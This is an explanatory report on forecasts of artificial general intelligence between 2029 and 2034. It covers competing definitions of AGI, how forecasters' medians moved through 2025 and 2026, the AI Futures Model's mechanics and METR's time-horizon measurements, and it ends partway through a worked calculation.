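# Forecasts of AGI between 2029 and 2034 and the conditions they depend on

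## What does a forecast of AGI between 2029 and 2034 claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats human experts at virtually all cognitive work. AI researchers, company founders, professional forecasters and a few small groups that build mathematical models of AI progress have forecast when it will arrive, and many of them now name a year between 2029 and 2034. Some company leaders expect it sooner, while estimates from large surveys of experts tend to be nearer 2050.

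A forecast of AGI between 2029 and 2034 includes a test for what counts as AGI, a probability that some AI will have passed it by a given year, and a list of things that must keep happening until then. Newspapers usually report only the year. Two forecasters who agree about everything AI does today can still publish dates ten years apart if they differ on the test, the probability, or what must keep happening.

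### Why the word needs a test

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. It compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and concludes that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions against treating even a full score as proof of AGI.

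People disagreed about what "AGI" means long before Astra. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field, thinks today's systems still fall short because they need the whole internet and vast computing power to learn what a better mind would learn from far less.

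A forecast that doesn't define "AGI" can therefore never be proved wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but its definition was too vague to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a more precise definition and puts the chance of meeting it by then at about 6%.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and largely gave up the term. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The two that matter most here are the Automated Coder (AC) and the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Other forecasters use their own tests. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, uses four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces in full. Thomas Kwa of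 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses the automation of AI research as his test in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, uses the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

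| Forecaster | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AC | Code so well that a leading lab would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Working test: with a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs |
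| Manifold, copying Metaculus | As one unified system: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test; assemble a complex model car from instructions; average 90% on a broad question set, with at least 75% in every subject; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first try |
| METR (Kwa) | Do more than 99% of AI research and development |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, in a product on sale |

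AC and Kwa's threshold concern only the work of AI developers, so a company could meet either with a system that is useless to a hospital or a law firm. TED-AI covers all desk work, though its working test is a little looser than its name suggests, because an AI can take over a job without matching the best person who does it.

The LEAP test adds conditions on cost and commercial availability, so a system that a lab keeps to itself does not count, and neither does one that costs ten times as much as the people it would replace. LEAP panelists also forecast the year when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, so their dates include the time experts take to be convinced.

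Metaculus' test differs from the others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls it too strict because it requires assembling a model car, and robotics lags behind the rest of AI. The review also considers the test too loose, because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

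### Why one person gives several dates

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave 2030 as his median for AC and 2031 for a superhuman AI researcher. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats these as separate steps. An AC writes and runs whatever experiments a lab wants, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. Once AI has that skill too, it can do all of AI research, and on this account its abilities spread to virtually every other kind of cognitive work only after that.

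The gaps between the steps are also uncertain forecasts. With parameters chosen by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, the model's middle run had five years between AC and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything. Lifland's own median was two years, because he thinks the model omits some things that would speed up progress, such as AI improving the design and production of chips.

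The wording of the question alone can change a forecast date even more. In a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. As 80,000 Hours observes, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the researchers' beliefs about AI do not easily explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps some imagined that people would keep certain jobs for humans, or perhaps they had not thought about it much.

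### Medians, ranges and conditions

Most dates in this debate are medians. A median of 2032 means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2032 and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and it doesn't show how wide the uncertainty is on either side.

A forecaster whose median for AGI falls between 2029 and 2034 may well think it more likely than not that AGI will arrive outside those years. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032, with a 25% chance of arrival by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041. Rough interpolation between those figures puts only about a quarter of the probability inside the years 2029 to 2034. The 75% date is about nine and a half years after the median, while the 25% date is less than five years before it. Such a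 skew is typical, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can be delayed for decades.

Forecasters also calculate medians in different ways. The Metaculus median summarises the opinions of many people. Kwa and the AI Futures Project run a model many times with different settings and report the middle result, which reflects only the uncertainties that the modeller included. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave late 2030 for AC, but he moved his personal median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it left out.

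A conditional forecast of AGI gives the chance of AGI if some condition holds, but not the chance that the condition holds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the difference between ordinary and conditional questions with an election. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win, while a conditional one is how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

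Forecasters have not always been clear about their conditions. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns, while some of its members were assuming there would be none. Since then, all its dates have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa sets similar conditions. He thinks every sensible model predicts superhuman AI researchers by 2035, provided that progress does not stall and nobody deliberately slows it.

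A forecast conditional on nobody slowing AI development can also be biased toward later dates. Governments are more likely to leave AI alone if it disappoints, so the futures without a slowdown may include a disproportionate number in which AGI arrives late anyway. The AI Futures Project avoids this by asking how fast development could go, regardless of how governments respond.

### The quantities behind the dates

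Models of AI progress use a few common terms. Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI. Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that gives the same ability for less compute. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with the old methods.

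Kwa's starting assumptions are that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and that methods become 5 times as efficient. Under these assumptions, a developer who trains a model with 100 units of compute in January 2026 would have 260 units a year later. Better methods would make each unit five times as effective, so the new model would be as capable as one trained with 1,300 units using the 2026 methods, a thirteenfold increase in effective compute. If both rates hold for a second year, effective compute reaches 169 times its original level, although hardware contributes less than a sevenfold increase. Counted in doublings, nearly two thirds of the growth comes from better methods.

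That larger share is also the least well measured. Estimating it requires a way to decide when two models are equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two approaches. One fixes a level of ability and tracks how the compute needed to reach it falls, and the other fixes the compute and tracks how ability rises. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured rate depends strongly on which older method is the baseline. The AI Futures Project keeps the concept but doubts that one number for training compute can still sum up what makes a model capable.

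The growth rate of compute also depends on what is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Kwa's figure is close to the rate for chips.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the ability of AI agents by their time horizon. Skilled people attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they need. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

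The name "time horizon" misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster. It also does not mean that the AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours, because the human comparison is closer to a new hire who does not know the project, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. One of the measure's main developers complains in a METR (2026) note that people overstate its precision. By May 2026 the best models had also begun to exceed the range it can measure reliably, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

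Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a group's work. In Kwa's simple formula, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work gives an uplift of 2, and automating 99% gives 100, which is why the last few per cent matter so much. Kwa estimated that *f* was between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Uplift is larger in coding than in research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, however quickly they write the code.

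### What smooth development assumes

Dates in the early 2030s generally rest on the assumption of smooth development, which has four parts.

The forecast assumes that money, chips, electricity and researchers will keep increasing on the projected schedule. Kwa projects that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and ever more slowly from 2030 on, while the number of researchers will double yearly until 2029 and then rise 10% a year. AGI comes sooner if inputs grow faster than this, and later if they grow more slowly. The delay from slower growth would probably be longer than the compute figures alone suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that many improvements in method help only at larger scale, so a shortage of compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

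These forecasts assume that AI can reach the AGI threshold with known methods, as developers keep finding things to scale up. So far these have ranged from training on more text to giving models more computation while they answer. Kokotajlo doubts most claims about AI's limits, but he finds two gaps plausible, which are learning continuously on the job and learning from as little data as people do. If either turns out to be essential and hard to achieve, AGI will arrive later, and trend lines can't show how much later. An unexpected breakthrough would bring it sooner.

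The forecast also depends on how much AI helps with AI research, which every serious model includes but to different degrees. Kwa assumes that AI never fully automates the research and does not model superhuman research taste. The AI Futures Project allows for both full automation and superhuman taste. If it is right, Kwa's date is too late. If AI helps its developers less than Kwa assumes, his date is too early.

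The forecast is conditional on nothing interrupting work on AI. A law, a war, a financial crash or a pause agreed among the labs would break this assumption, and could only delay AGI. Anyone who uses a conditional median as an unconditional prediction has to add the expected delay, which depends on how likely an interruption seems.

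## Who has forecast these years, and how have their dates moved?

In early 2025 the best-known forecasts put AGI before 2029. Over the next twelve months most people who publish detailed forecasts chose later dates, many in the early 2030s. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier again, and by November some of them expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

### The early predictions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That puts the date between January 2027 and January 2028, though his test is slightly easier than AGI, since most humans are not experts. Anthropic's own prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 falls at the early end of that range. Ryan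 Greenblatt, who analysed the prediction for Redwood Research, thought some of the company's phrases, such as "we expect", implied a probability above 50%, though other statements sounded less sure. He expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that the prediction was wrong. By early 2027 he expected only AI that might double the speed of research engineering inside the leading labs, and that would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day.

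The ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If he meant two or three thousand days, his estimate falls between early 2030 and late 2032. That is within this report's window, but the estimate is for superintelligence, which is far beyond AGI. Altman has become less specific about AGI itself. At the end of 2025 he told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that the term is underdefined and that he would like people to agree AGI has already gone by.

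Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, gave the earliest date. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, and in any case within two years. Both deadlines had passed before Huang and Brockman announced AGI in September 2026. Musk's miss was unusual for a company leader. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and judged the leaders only a little too optimistic.

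The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did more than any of these remarks to fix the year 2027 in public debate. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, summarises the plot in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, the automated coders speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

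When the *AI 2027* team began drafting in early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says they left the story's dates mostly unchanged because moving them by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The team still thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year, though their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

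### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo had kept a 2027 median for about two years, since joining OpenAI in late 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his later medians and Lifland's, using TED-AI as its definition of AGI. Kokotajlo's moved to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 in August and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, and was January 2035 in January 2026.

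Both men had moved their dates decades closer before delaying them by a few years in 2025. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of about 2070, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

Slower AI progress than expected explains only part of that delay, and much of it came from forecasters correcting their own model. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's preferred settings gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of AC. A comparable run of the group's earlier model gave January 2027. About two of the five years between those dates came from assuming that AI helps its developers less before it can automate coding. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI helps. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old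 model left out. Only about 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than the team expected.

Greenblatt's change of mind that summer had more to do with events. At the start of 2025 he had thought a sudden leap plausible, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the summer, but GPT-5 was released in August without such a leap. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress was therefore fast by historical standards but slower than in the fastest futures he had allowed for.

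His test for AGI is the full automation of AI research and development. To meet it by the start of 2029, he reasoned, AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the length of the tasks it can complete to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected AI to need more than another year to do all research engineering, and some months beyond that to do the rest of the research. Because progress had been steady, he cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. This raised the probability he gave to the four years between those dates from 25% to 30%.

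Metaculus forecasts moved the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both dates two years later than a year before. In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away. The February figures predate most of what changed other forecasters' minds in 2026.

### How a delay "to 2034" spread

When the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its prediction. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo as saying "around 2030". Readers could easily mistake 2034 for Kokotajlo's own date.

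In its January clarification, the group objected to how newspapers had handled its numbers. The project's website showed a run with Lifland's settings by default, and reporters presented it as Kokotajlo's view. The website now opens with Kokotajlo's settings. Reporters also compared the most likely year in the old scenario with the new model's output at its median settings, which are different statistics. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years since the scenario came out, from 2028 to December 2030. Some articles also implied that the team had once been confident of 2027, which it never was.

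Later accounts gave 2034 as a date for AGI rather than superintelligence. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote in October that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. But 2034 was the date for superintelligence under his colleague's settings, and by October Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was no later than 2029.

### Sooner dates in 2026

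Forecasts began to shorten with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps without supervision. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed them as needing another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts this and attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial projects alone. It had none of the new abilities, such as learning on the job, that critics had thought agents would need.

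In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and they now estimated 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the length of tasks he thought an AC would need to complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. That reduction was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and someone who kept the three-year requirement would have moved their forecast less on the same evidence.

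Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029 and Lifland's at around mid-2033. Both medians therefore fell between 2029 and 2034 for a few months in 2026.

In the same month, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI research automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%, after having lowered it to 15% following GPT-5, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains. He was surprised by the size of the software projects AI could finish when it could easily check its own work. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put them at about twenty times as long. He had also seen AI make poor judgements whenever checking was difficult, which is one reason he did not raise his probability further.

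Greenblatt also gave dates for a milestone he calls parity. AI has reached parity in a field when an organisation would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing everyone who works in that field. His median for parity in AI research was early 2031, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's was early 2030. For parity across the physical industries that AI depends on, such as mining and chip manufacture, Cotra's median was mid-2032 and Greenblatt's was late 2034, though his version of that test also includes the ability to win wars.

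Greenblatt's dates also show why subtracting one median from another can mislead. His medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about three and a half years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate. Adding a lab's "two years to the next stage" to someone's median for the previous stage therefore gives a median for the next stage that is too early.

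FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasts, including the company's own and those of Metaculus, Amodei and the AI safety researcher Yoshua Bengio. It compares them by when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch acknowledges that this stretches some forecasters' definitions. Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier. From January to April 2026, every forecaster who changed a date moved it earlier.

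FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because anyone who expects to shorten a forecast next month has reason to shorten it today. Kokotajlo openly broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that private information pushed him toward shorter timelines and that he expected his next update to shorten them. It did.

The forecasters also listen to one another, so fifteen of them moving together is weaker evidence than fifteen independent changes of opinion would be. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 followed an argument by Lifland and a colleague, and he announced his August 2025 date after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland attributes part of his own shift in 2024 to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

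Opinion outside this group was moving too. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He thought there were no longer any strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI coming soon. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated in July that his timeline had shortened by about a year since January. He now found full automation of AI research in 2028 plausible, but still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

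### The AI Futures Project leaves the window

The group's August update brought its dates only slightly closer. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had become less confident about the near term, with his most likely year moving from 2027 to 2028 and his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 falling from 25% to 23%. Brendan Halstead, in his first published forecast, gave a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

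The next revision, on 10 November, was far larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

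The trigger was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. By that estimate, AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In April the group had thought events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

The forecast depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion. Even if they are right, a superhuman AI researcher would still fall short of AGI. Adding Greenblatt's gap of 1.75 years, which starts from a somewhat easier milestone, would put TED-AI between late 2028 and late 2029. He expects the gap to be shorter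 if the first milestone comes early, so TED-AI could arrive before 2029.

### Google DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who runs Google DeepMind, moved his AGI forecast earlier during 2026. At Davos in January, he said AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036. A few months later, he said at Stanford that it might come in "2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026) compares the two remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

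At Davos he had said that an AGI would need every human cognitive ability, including the kind of creativity that produced general relativity, and physical skill too. In October he again required the full range of cognitive abilities, and proposed training a system only on knowledge available in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. The cognitive requirement seems to have stayed about as hard while the date came several years closer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, prefers the January answer and rules out AGI this decade.

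Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgency is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the subject seriously. 80,000 Hours gives company leaders credit for seeing unreleased systems before anyone else, but warns that they need to raise money.

In December 2025 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his test requires a system to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and teams with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of trying. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls* (2026) reports that he still held to 50% in September 2026, when he also called it premature to say that AGI had arrived. In late November he raised the figure to 65%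 for the period before 2028. Inc. Russia links the change to a run of scientific results that included an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Legg's minimal AGI matches an ordinary person. He calls AI that equals experts "full AGI" and expects it three to six years later, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. His forecast is one of the most quoted for imminent AGI, but it places expert-level AI in almost the same years as forecasts that sound more cautious.

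### The dates side by side

Lab leaders usually give a range or a single probability, so the last column shows a median only where the forecaster gave one.

| Forecaster | Test | Date of forecast | Median, or date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2025 | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | January 2026 | December 2030 |
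| Kokotajlo | AC | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | April 2025 | 2031 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | January 2026 | January 2035 |
| Lifland | AC | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Probably during 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | August 2025 | 45% by the start of 2033 |
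| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | April 2026 | Early 2031 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Cited April 2026 | Early 2030 |
| Metaculus | Four conditions, including assembling a model car | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | January 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
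| Legg | Minimal AGI | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |

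## How does a measured trend become a date?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have drawn most of their dates since December 2025 from the AI Futures Model, a simulation with 33 adjustable settings. Their group measures how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving, decides how capable an Automated Coder (AC) would have to be, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. The simulation then continues past that point to estimate how fast AI would improve while doing more and more of the research itself. Evidence determines only some of the settings, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

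### From coding to superintelligence

METR plots time horizons against model release dates. Extending the trend assumes that companies will keep adding chips and staff at today's rate, and Lifland doubts they can. He told AXRP that Anthropic is hiring researchers too fast to keep it up into the 2030s, and that spending on chips will also slow unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then.

The AI Futures Model therefore measures progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. The group estimates how much effective compute has to grow for the time horizon to double. It then counts the doublings between today's horizon and the one an AC would need to estimate how much effective compute an AC would take. The required horizon is a guess. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo set it at three years of human work, completed with 80% reliability, and Lifland at around 125 years.

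How soon developers get there depends partly on how much AI helps them on the way. The model treats coding as a large collection of tasks of varying difficulty, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The group fits the curve so that it matches AI's estimated uplift today and covers every coding task at the AC level.

More coding labour lets a lab run more experiments, but only up to a point. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way. In the model, coding speed therefore grows with roughly the square root of the number of coders, so a hundred times as many coders speed up coding about tenfold. Experiments also need chips, which faster coding does not provide.

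The model multiplies the rate of experiments by research taste to get research effort, *R*. The efficiency of AI software, *S*, then grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *R*

where β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.4 times the effort of the doubling before it to take the same time. If β is 1, it needs twice the effort. Multiplying *S* by training compute gives effective compute, which feeds back into how much of the coding AI can do.

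Once an AC exists, choosing good experiments matters more than writing the code for them, so the next stage of the model depends on research taste. With Lifland's settings, the median researcher at a leading lab has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that the experiments they choose are 3.7 times as valuable. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses. At first it replaces only the weakest, which barely raises the lab's average. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's. Kwa suspects that the model understates the value of the best researchers, because they set the direction for everyone else. If so, the model also overstates the benefit of AI with middling taste and understates the benefit of AI with excellent taste.

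After that, AI researchers build better AI researchers. To see whether this progress would accelerate, suppose a lab gets no new chips and only taste improves. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute *S*, research effort grows in proportion to *S*^*m* and the difficulty of finding ideas in proportion to *S*^β. When *m* is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, which the group calls a taste-only singularity. This happened in 38% of the runs with Lifland's settings in December 2025. In the median case, without new chips or better coding, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which helps explain why the middle run needed five years to get from AC to superintelligence.

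In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added to their model the time it takes to train a new AI before a better method brings any benefit, which makes the very fastest runs rarer. The group says the model still converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. That conversion is needed to turn a forecast about AI labs into a forecast of AGI.

### METR's measurements

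The first version of the model took its trend from METR's time horizons alone. According to a review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed human testers on the tasks, paid them extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI models had no time limit and failed only by submitting a wrong answer. On that scale, GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 50 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours. The horizon had doubled about every seven months.

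Task length is based only on the times of people who succeed. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host and a METR employee at the time, pointed out to Lifland that a task one person in ten thousand can do in an hour therefore counts as a one-hour task, although almost everybody would fail it.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, with more long ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. This raises its growth from less than fivefold a year to almost sevenfold. METR attributes the change to new estimates for models it had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In April the AI Futures Project gave the steeper trend as one reason for its earlier dates.

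Kokotajlo expected the pace to slow. From 2024, companies put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. They could increase that compute quickly because it started small, but once it makes up most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and forecasts the slowdown for 2026 or 2027.

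On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

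That weakness matters most for the model's second stage, since research taste is a kind of judgement. If it lasts, an AC could arrive on trend while a SAR is still a long way off. However, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and the models METR tested failed on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

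Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the trend itself, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark, and ordinary work is messier. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so it can't show how far real work lags behind the chart at the company where METR found the largest speed-up.

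### Why the shape of the curve matters

If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of effective compute, the horizon grows exponentially. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less than the one before, growth is superexponential, and the horizon reaches infinity at a definite point. One setting in the model controls this, with 1.0 meaning that every doubling takes the same amount and 0.9 meaning that each takes 10% less than the last.

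A simplified calculation in calendar time starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured in May 2026, and assumes the next doubling will take the four months that Kokotajlo estimated in April. At 2,000 hours to a working year, a one-year horizon is about 9.3 doublings away and a 125-year horizon about 16.3.

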